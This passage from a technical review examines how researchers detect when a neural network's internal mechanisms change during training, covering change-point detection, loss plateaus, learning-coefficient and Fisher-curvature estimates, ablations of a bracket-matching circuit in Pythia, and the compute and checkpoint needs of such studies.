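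The dates are uncertain. For the category that tests questions out of embedded "wh" clauses, CUSUM gives step 350 and ruptures gives step 9,750. For several kinds of agreement between determiners and nouns, CUSUM gives step 20,000 and ruptures gives step 6,850. All the dates from ruptures fall on five checkpoints between steps 3,450 and 9,750, which suggests that the search considered only a few candidates. The study also covers only one random seed. Its settings raise the learning rate over 32,000 steps, which is longer than the run, so the growing size of the updates may explain part of the timing.

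### What a change point says about mechanism

Change-point detection returns a date for a shift in a score even when the score didn't change abruptly. Suppose a score rises steadily through 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 over six checkpoints. Splitting after the second gives averages of 1.5 and 4.5, and splitting after the fourth gives 2.5 and 5.5. The difference is 3 at every possible split, so it gives CUSUM no basis for choosing one, and a little noise decides the date. With scores of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, the difference is 1 in the middle and at most 0.75 elsewhere, so the date marks an actual jump. A detector should therefore report how much better the chosen split is than its neighbours, and compare how well a sudden jump and a steady slope fit the scores.

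Knowing when a jump happened does not identify the mechanism behind it. Manna and colleagues propose that the early errors come from word-pair statistics. One category contrasts "Patrick is irritating to talk to", which is grammatical, with "Patrick is about to talk to", which is not. After "is", the word "about" is 649 times as common as "irritating", so a model that uses only neighbouring words assigns the wrong sentence a higher probability. Among the categories that could test the hypothesis, the researchers judged by eye that it fits 12 of the 14 the model got wrong and all 30 it got right. When they published, they had not yet checked these judgements against an actual word-pair model.

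If the hypothesis is correct, a mechanism that uses longer context may have replaced the word-pair mechanism in the nine categories that went from wrong to right. But the word-pair mechanism could also still be active and outweighed by the newer one, like the copying that a later head suppressed in Pythia. The score would reverse in either case, so ablations would be needed to tell which happened.

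The absence of a change point is also weak evidence that the mechanism is unchanged, since heads in Pythia exchanged roles while the task scores stayed level. It shows at most that the measured score didn't shift enough for the method to detect.

### What changes during a loss plateau

Measurements of a network's internals can change before any output improves. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on simple tasks in which the loss stays level for a while and then drops suddenly. In their main task, the network reads 16 numbers and must copy the first, then give the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For example, an input that starts 3, 9, 12 gives an output that starts 3, 12, 4. Every training step used new sequences.

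During the plateau, the network had a partial solution: it copied the first number correctly and got most of the rest wrong, often by repeating one token. After about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its output tokens were identical to the token that followed. When the task was to add two numbers of up to four digits, the partial solution was to predict the sum's leading digit, which is always 0 or 1.

The average cosine similarity between the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it holds at each position, rose to about 0.95 across the output positions except the first. Parallel lists have a similarity of 1, so these states pointed in almost the same direction, which makes it hard for the network to give different answers at different positions.

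Gopalani and Hu also measured what share of the attention at each output position goes to the input numbers it needs. This share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share was already rising, and both the repetition and the similarity of the hidden states were falling.

They then intervened to check whether attention was the bottleneck. Multiplying the attention on the needed positions by 10 from the start shortened the plateau and kept the similarity below about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. When they gave a new network the trained attention weights and embeddings and trained only the rest, the plateau disappeared. Supplying the trained MLP layer instead did not help. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation in time, because changing the attention changed when the drop occurred.

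Like restricted loss, the attention measure is a progress measure that the researchers could define only by using the finished network's attention pattern. Measuring the similarity of hidden states requires no such knowledge, and high similarity also occurs in larger models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, similarity rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600.

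Both measures track a mechanism forming from a poor starting state. A network that replaces one working mechanism with another need not pass through such a state, so its hidden states could stay distinct throughout.

### A switch that the test set misses

Suppose a network adds two four-digit numbers. To get the leading digit of the answer, it has to determine whether the thousands column produces a carry. A complete mechanism checks all four columns, while a shortcut ignores the units. The two disagree only if the thousands, hundreds and tens digits each add up to 9 and the units add up to 10 or more. For example, 4,726 + 5,274 = 10,000, so the leading digit should be 1, but the shortcut misses the carry and gives 0.

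With random digits, this happens with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.00045, or about once in 2,200 sums. A random test set of 1,250 sums therefore has a 57% chance of containing no such case. Suppose that training replaces the complete mechanism with the shortcut, and that the test set contains no such case.

- Test accuracy stays at 100%. If the two mechanisms are equally confident, the loss on every test digit also returns to its old value.

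- A skill score for ordinary carries stays the same. Only a score for chains of three nines would fall, and someone would have to think of testing them.

- The loss on fresh sums rises, but very little. If the shortcut gives the right leading digit a probability of 1% in the rare cases, it loses 4.6 nats there, which adds about 0.0004 nats to the average over all five output digits.

- POLCA might show a trace. If the decay of the old mechanism raises the loss on a test digit by 0.01 nats along one direction, while the growth of the new one lowers it by 0.01 along another, the ordinary loss doesn't move but both parts do. If the network is already nearly certain of every answer, both parts are close to zero and there is nothing to see.

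- The attention from the leading digit's position to the units digits may fall to almost nothing, on every sum and not just the rare ones. That change is visible in the test set if somebody looks at the right attention pattern.

Per-example losses and skill scores can't detect a replacement that leaves every measured output alone, however finely researchers split the data. The trajectory analysis of the regression transformers has the same limit, because it also works on predictions. Internal signals can respond, but each has a price:

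| Signal | What someone must know beforehand | Main cost at each checkpoint | Can it change while every measured output stays the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on each example | nothing | one pass over the test set | no |
| Skill score | which skill to test | one pass over the test pairs | no |
| POLCA | nothing | gradients for every example, plus curvature | only through contributions that cancel |
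| Similarity of hidden states | nothing | one pass | yes |
| Attention to the needed positions | the finished attention pattern | one pass | yes |
| Restricted and excluded loss | the finished circuit | one pass with ablations | yes |
| Local learning coefficient | nothing | thousands of sampling steps | yes, as on the corner episodes of the grid world |

The local learning coefficient's main advantage over signals that need less compute is therefore narrow. It can respond to a change that doesn't appear in any output, and it doesn't require a known circuit, but hidden-state similarity shares both properties and needs much less compute. When a loss or skill score does change, a per-example record will usually locate the change more precisely and with less compute, because it also identifies which examples changed.

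Barez and colleagues describe another test that takes little compute and compares two checkpoints directly. Researchers move the parameters in a straight line from one checkpoint to the other and measure the loss along the way. A bump in the loss suggests that the two networks use different mechanisms, even if both checkpoints have the same loss. In the addition example, this would need only the ordinary test set. But a path without a bump does not establish that the mechanism stayed the same, and late in training even separate continuations of a run tend to have no bump between them.

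## Measurements in models with billions of parameters

The coefficient curves described so far come from small networks. At a billion parameters, nobody knows the true coefficient, and there is usually no independently identified circuit to compare an estimate with. Two studies of the Pythia models follow checkpoints through training and find substitutes for these checks. One compares the estimate with how much rounding the weights tolerate, and the other with a circuit that the researchers had already found by ablation. According to Ji and colleagues, Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied related methods in 2026 to a reward model with 9 billion parameters, which scores another model's answers during training.

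### Rounding the weights as an independent check

If a network's parameters can change without raising the loss, rounding them coarsely should not raise it much either. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, used this idea to check the local learning coefficient in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, compressing saved checkpoints in four steps.

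1. Choose a range from −*m* to *m*, and move any weight outside it to the nearer end.

2. Divide the range into *n*_q evenly spaced intervals and round every weight to the nearest mark, which takes log₂ *n*_q bits per weight.

3. Search for the *m* that gives the lowest loss.

4. Find the smallest *n*_q that raises the loss by no more than 0.5. A checkpoint that needs a larger *n*_q is harder to compress.

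The volume law for the coefficient suggests how the two quantities should be related. If the marks are a distance *h* apart, each rounded setting stands for a cell whose volume is proportional to *h*^*d*, where *d* is the number of parameters. Rounding is roughly safe while the cell is no larger than the volume of settings within the loss tolerance ε, which is proportional to ε^λ. Setting the two equal gives the number of bits per weight:

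$$b = \log_2\frac{1}{h} = \frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

In a network with 1,000 parameters and a coefficient of 200, halving the tolerance would take another 0.2 bits per weight. This is a heuristic, because a cell with a small enough volume can still extend outside a narrow valley. Urdshals and colleagues prove a related result for a certain code that transmits a model followed by *n* data points. The length of the model's description grows like λ log *n*, the same term as in the free energy formula.

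Over a large range of checkpoints, the critical *n*_q increased linearly with the estimated coefficient, with an *R*² of 0.98 for the models in the main results. Rounding involves no sampling, so SGLD errors would be unlikely to produce this agreement. The agreement is good evidence that the estimates are informative for models of this size.

The agreement is weaker evidence for the formula. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives at most half a bit per weight, while the rounding scheme cannot use fewer than 2 bits. The formula describes very small tolerances, not ones as large as 0.5. The line was also fitted without the checkpoints that did not fit the linear range.

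The comparison also doesn't test whether either quantity can detect a change of mechanism. Both rose as training went on, and any two steadily rising curves will correlate. Evidence of detection would be a bump in both curves at the same time as a change that someone had dated by other means. A rounding curve would at least be easy to produce, since it takes only forward passes. But it gives a single number for the whole network, so it would miss the same changes as the whole-network coefficient.

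### A bracket circuit to compare with

Ji and colleagues chose a task with a known algorithm. The model reads a string of nested brackets of four types and has to predict the next closing bracket. After "{ (", the correct prediction is ")", and after that "}". The standard algorithm keeps a stack (a list of the brackets still open) and closes the most recent one first.

The model tested was the billion-parameter version of Pythia, which has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and an MLP, for 144 components in total. It learned the task only partly. At the end of training, its top prediction was the right closing bracket at 59.5% of the scored positions. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal at those positions. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

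The researchers identified the circuit without using any geometry. They ablated each component, then restored components one at a time until the model recovered 80% of its original score, which is the gap between the logits of the right closing bracket and a wrong one. Further tests assigned roles to 26 components in five stages:

- The first layer's MLP and all eight of its heads encode the current bracket.

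- Five MLPs and three heads in the next five layers update the stack.

- Five later heads read off which type of bracket must close next.

- The MLP in layer 11 turns that type into a closing bracket. (Ji and colleagues number layers and heads from zero.)

- The last three MLPs shape the final prediction.

They then checked the assignment on new strings. Removing the 24 directions that encode the stack from the second group's outputs cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. The circuit is therefore a solid reference for the finished model. The evidence for earlier checkpoints is weaker, because the researchers validated these directions only at the end of training. However, they ablated every component at all 154 checkpoints, so the causal effects they compare with the geometry don't depend on the final circuit.

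### Curvature as a sum and as a count

Ji and colleagues perturb the weights of one component at a time and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and those of the unperturbed checkpoint. They scale each perturbation to the typical size of the weights it affects, so a radius *r* of 0.1 means random changes of about 10%.

For small disturbances the divergence is a quadratic function, whose curvatures μ are the eigenvalues of the component's Fisher information matrix. The paper defines the Fisher trace as half the sum of these curvatures. The trace multiplied by *r*² is the average divergence that a random disturbance causes. One head in the circuit has a trace of 0.050 at the end of training, so a random change of about 10% to its weights causes an average divergence of roughly 0.0005 nats.

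The other summary is the quadratic formula for the coefficient estimate with τ*r*² set to a million, so a direction counts as constrained if its curvature is above about one millionth. The result is half the number of constrained directions. Ji and colleagues call it the large-temperature count, although τ is an inverse temperature.

A count and a sum can disagree. Compare a component that has one direction of curvature 1 with another that has 100 directions of curvature 0.01:

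| | Fisher trace | Count at τ*r*² = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One direction, curvature 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 directions, curvature 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |
| One direction, curvature 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

If there is only one curvature, doubling it doubles the trace but does not change the count. The count also depends on the threshold. In Pythia, it grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in τ*r*² and never levelled off. The billion-parameter model has no clear divide between constrained and free directions, so the coefficient does not settle on a single value at these settings.

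Ji and colleagues computed both quantities directly from the curvatures, using a method that estimates a matrix's spectrum by multiplying the matrix by a few random vectors. They also defined a region in which the model's predictions count as preserved, where the divergence is at most 0.02 nats, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and no weight matrix moves by more than half its typical size.

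Within this region, anything beyond curvature contributed a median of only 0.032% of the coefficient estimate at τ*r*² = 10,000. In theory, the coefficient has an advantage over the Hessian because it can distinguish a quartic direction from an unused one, but the contribution beyond curvature was so small that this made almost no difference here. At these settings, a coefficient estimate for one component of Pythia was in practice a measure of curvature.

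### What followed the causal effects

To see whether geometry and causal effect change together, Ji and colleagues correlated the changes in the two between neighbouring checkpoints, after removing what the loss, the size of the weights and the training step could explain. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two series of changes always rise and fall in the same order. In the last column of the table, the median effects of the whole population replace each component's own ablation effects.

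| Median correlation of changes | All 144 components | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | With the population's median effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Count | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |

The trace correlated positively with causal effect for 97% of components. But the correlation was about as high with the median effects as with each component's own effects, so the trace mostly follows a trend that the whole model shares. The traces of different components had very similar histories, with a median fall by a factor of 9.4 and a rise late in training. Such a curve could help to show that the model is changing, but it is little help in identifying which component is responsible.

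The count is more specific to its component, but it is weakest in the circuit, where a detector would need it most. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the difference between sums and counts. Once a circuit component has formed, its effect grows along directions that are already constrained, so the count can miss the growth of an existing mechanism. This insensitivity would be useful in a detector of replacement if the count reliably responded when a mechanism formed or disappeared, but the correlations don't establish that it does.

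The gain Fisher measures how strongly the predictions respond when a component's output is scaled up or down very slightly. Ablation scales the same output to zero, so the near-perfect agreement between the two is less impressive than it looks. The gain Fisher does have a practical advantage, because ablation requires choosing what to replace the output with.

A component's trace can also change because weights elsewhere in the model have changed. Ji and colleagues tested this by building hybrid models that took a component's weights, the layers before it, and the rest of the network from different checkpoints. On average, the component's own weights accounted for only 21% of the change in its trace, the earlier layers for 35% and the rest for 44%. The earlier layers caused the late rise in the trace, while the components' own weights alone would have lowered it. Someone who inspected a head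 because its trace was rising could therefore easily miss the weights that caused the rise.

At the final checkpoint, an estimate of the coefficient ranked the 144 components in roughly the same order as ablation did, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation was 0.16, and slightly negative among the heads alone. The natural sample had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for it. Still, removing the stack directions also lowered accuracy on natural text, so the model uses at least part of the same mechanism there.

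The correlations also depend on the choice of units. When Ji and colleagues disturbed all weights by the same absolute amount, instead of in proportion to their typical size, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. This is evidence against treating the 0.16 as a fixed property of the model, since changing a convention can produce quite different levels of agreement from the same checkpoint.

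### Redundant heads and a takeover

The eight heads of the first layer can partly stand in for one another. Ji and colleagues compared the drop in score from removing all eight together with the sum of the drops from removing each alone.

| Step | Drop when all eight are removed | Sum of the eight separate drops |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
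| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000 the model depended heavily on the group of eight heads but hardly at all on any single head. By the end of training, the heads' separate effects almost added up to their joint effect. The model's score was practically the same at both checkpoints (3.55 and 3.54), although its accuracy fluctuated in between. This is a large internal reorganisation but not a replacement, because the same eight heads are involved throughout and nobody has shown that they switched to a different algorithm.

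Changes in the sum of the eight traces had a correlation of 0.71 with changes in the sum of the separate ablation effects, but 0.03 with changes in the joint effect, the drop from removing all eight heads together. An estimate of the coefficient for the whole group didn't follow the joint effect either. It rose from 1.80 at step 32,000 to 3.90 at the end, while the joint effect fell from 2.80 to 1.56.

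This matters for a takeover, because there may be a period when both the old and the new component can do the job. Ji and colleagues give a small example of redundancy with two components of strength *a* and *b* and the output

$$f(a,b) = a + b - ab$$

When both strengths are 1, the output is 1. Removing either component leaves it at 1, and removing both makes it 0. The squared error near this point is (*a* − 1)²(*b* − 1)², which stays at zero if only one strength changes. Each component therefore has a coefficient of zero on its own, as if it were unused, and the pair has a coefficient of 1/2.

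The same function can describe a whole takeover. Suppose the old component *a* works alone at first, the new component *b* grows to full strength, and *a* then decays. The output stays at 1 throughout. The last two columns give how steeply the error rises as each strength changes, measured by the coefficient of the squared displacement.

| *a* | *b* | Drop without *a* | Drop without *b* | Drop without both | Steepness along *a* | Steepness along *b* |
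|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The pair's coefficient is 1/2 in every row, so a curve for the whole network would stay flat throughout this takeover. The separate curves do show it, but halfway through, both components look idle in them. The sum of the two steepnesses dips to zero and recovers, while the true dependence never changes. In principle someone could look for such a dip, but in Pythia it would have to stand out against the general fall in the components' traces.

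Some of the circuit's heads did change roles during training. On strings with two bracket types, removing head 4 of layer 7 lowered the score by 0.28 at step 1,000 but raised it by 0.24 at step 32,000. Head 2 of the same layer had no useful effect at step 1,000 and contributed 0.22 at the end. This resembles the handovers between heads that Tigges and colleagues found in a smaller Pythia model. The step of the algorithm that these heads perform may have stayed the same.

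The trace is poorly suited to tracking such a change of sign because it can't be negative. A head that works against the right answer can have as large a trace as one that supports it. On the strings with four bracket types, head 4's trace rose from 0.031 at step 32,000 to 0.050 at the end of training, although removing the head helped the model on the two-type strings at both checkpoints.

Measuring components in pairs might recover some of what the single measurements miss. Ji and colleagues computed how much changing one component alters the model's response to another, and compared this with the part of a joint ablation's effect that the separate ablations don't explain. For 43 pairs from the circuit, the median correlation over training was weak but replicated, at 0.14 to 0.16 on three fresh sets of strings, compared with 0.05 for 43 control pairs. Measuring every pair would take much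 more work, since 144 components form 10,296 pairs.

### How far the sampler moved the weights

Most estimates of the local learning coefficient in trained networks rely on SGLD, which Ji and colleagues also ran on every component at every checkpoint. With their settings, the median distance between the sampler's start and end points was 4.8 times the typical weight size. None of the runs they checked ended inside the region where the model's predictions are preserved.

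When the sampler moved all the weights of the final checkpoint, the average loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats. Guessing evenly among Pythia's 50,304 tokens gives 10.83, so the sampler was measuring a network that had lost nearly everything it had learned. Random noise with no gradient gave a loss of 11.59. The loss therefore had only a modest influence on where the sampler went.

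Ji and colleagues then tried the standard settings of a widely available software library. The pull towards the checkpoint was much stronger, but the weights still moved by three to seven times their typical size, and the estimate was negative in at least 21 of 24 conditions. Limiting this movement to 5% of the typical weight size would take a pull thousands of times stronger still. At that strength, the samples would reflect the artificial pull, and the gradient would hardly matter.

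Over training, the SGLD estimates rose together with the model's internal record of how far back the matching open bracket is, with a median correlation of 0.46 after controlling for loss, weight size and training step. However, the changes in the two between neighbouring checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.02. The estimates followed a slow trend and were not useful for finding when anything happened.

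It is unclear whether this criticism applies to Urdshals and colleagues, because they used a version of SGLD that adapts its step for each weight, which Ji and colleagues did not test. The agreement with rounding suggests that this version's estimates are informative at a coarse scale. The tolerated loss increase of 0.5 is also coarse, well above the maximum change of 0.1 nats that Ji and colleagues consider safe.

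### What the measurements cost

The settings of the SGLD sweep allow a rough calculation. For one component at one checkpoint, it used two sampling chains of 160 updates. If each update processes one batch of eight strings of 128 tokens, that makes

$$2 \times 160 \times 8 \times 128 = 327{,}680 \text{ tokens}$$

Over 144 components and 154 checkpoints, this comes to about 7.3 billion tokens. Pythia was trained for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens each, or roughly 290 billion tokens, so the sweep uses about 2.5% as many tokens as training did, for a single task. An estimate for the whole model takes only slightly more tokens than one for a single component. Whole-model estimates at all 154 checkpoints would use about 66 million tokens, or 0.02% of the training total. Most of the tokens in the sweep are therefore used to find where in the network a change occurred.

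Measuring the curvature spectrum avoids the sampler but takes more computation. Ji and colleagues used 128 matrix–vector products per component and checkpoint, each on a batch of 128 strings. That is up to 2.1 million tokens per estimate and 46 billion in total, about 16% of Pythia's training tokens. Each product also takes more computation than an ordinary gradient, though reusing the computation of earlier layers reduces the total.

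Ablating a component takes one forward pass over the same batch, which comes to about 360 million tokens for all components and checkpoints. For an already chosen task, ablation therefore takes far less compute than either geometric measurement and gives the causal effect directly. The geometric measurements in this study also needed a chosen task, because the researchers computed them on bracket strings. Repeating them for every behaviour of interest would multiply the compute required.

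### What a test on a large training run would need

The first requirement is closely spaced checkpoints. Even Pythia's usual spacing of about 2 billion tokens can be too wide. Head 4 of layer 7 went from helping to hurting between steps 1,000 and 3,000, with only one checkpoint in between.

Such a study requires intermediate checkpoints from training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, notes that even developers who release their models' weights rarely release the intermediate states. The institute has published 380 checkpoints for its own six models, which range from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, along with their training logs and data. Pythia and OLMo-2 also have public intermediate checkpoints.

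The K2-Horizon checkpoints are much sparser than Pythia's relative to the length of training. The 7-billion-parameter model has 70 checkpoints, and its pre-training alone covered about 22 trillion tokens. If all 70 came from pre-training, they would be over 300 billion tokens apart on average, which is more than Pythia's entire training run. Some come from later stages, so the actual average gap in pre-training is wider.

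The number of tokens needed to close those gaps depends on how many components there are and on the spacing between checkpoints. This model has 36 layers, each with 32 heads and an MLP, for a total of 1,188 components. Each estimate takes 330,000 tokens, so measuring every component takes about 390 million tokens per checkpoint.

| Spacing of checkpoints | Number in pre-training | Storage at 18 GB each | SGLD tokens as a share of training |
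|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion tokens | about 73 | 1.3 TB | 0.13% |
| 2 billion tokens, as in Pythia | about 11,000 | 200 TB | 19% |

A developer could reduce this by tracking only the whole model at most checkpoints and examining its components where the whole-model curve changes. The risk, as the two-component example shows, is that this curve might not change at all.

The test would also need reference circuits for both the old and the new mechanism, so that researchers could ablate them separately and together. The bracket circuit is only one mechanism, which grows and shifts between heads. Neither Urdshals and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues tested a case in which one algorithm replaces another. The grid-world agents, whose coefficient changed on episodes where both policies were perfect, are far smaller.

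Researchers also need to measure the number of false alarms. With 144 components and 153 intervals between checkpoints, there are 22,032 chances for a curve to jump. If only 1% of the unimportant ones produced an alarm, researchers would need to investigate about 220. Ji and colleagues included comparison components, and their results suggest the false alarm rate could be high, because the Fisher trace followed causal changes almost as well outside the circuit as inside it.

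Comparison runs would help to estimate that rate. Two pairs of K2-Horizon models trained on identical batches of data, so a bump that appears at the same point in both members of a pair may come from the data. Hoogland and colleagues could repeat their small training runs with different random seeds, but this is rarely affordable for models with billions of parameters.

After pre-training the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy for each of five areas, then merged the copies' weights in a few minutes. A merge has no training steps, so it produces no loss curve or intermediate checkpoints. Researchers could still compare the model's mechanisms before and after the merge, but only with tools that work on two checkpoints that may be far apart.
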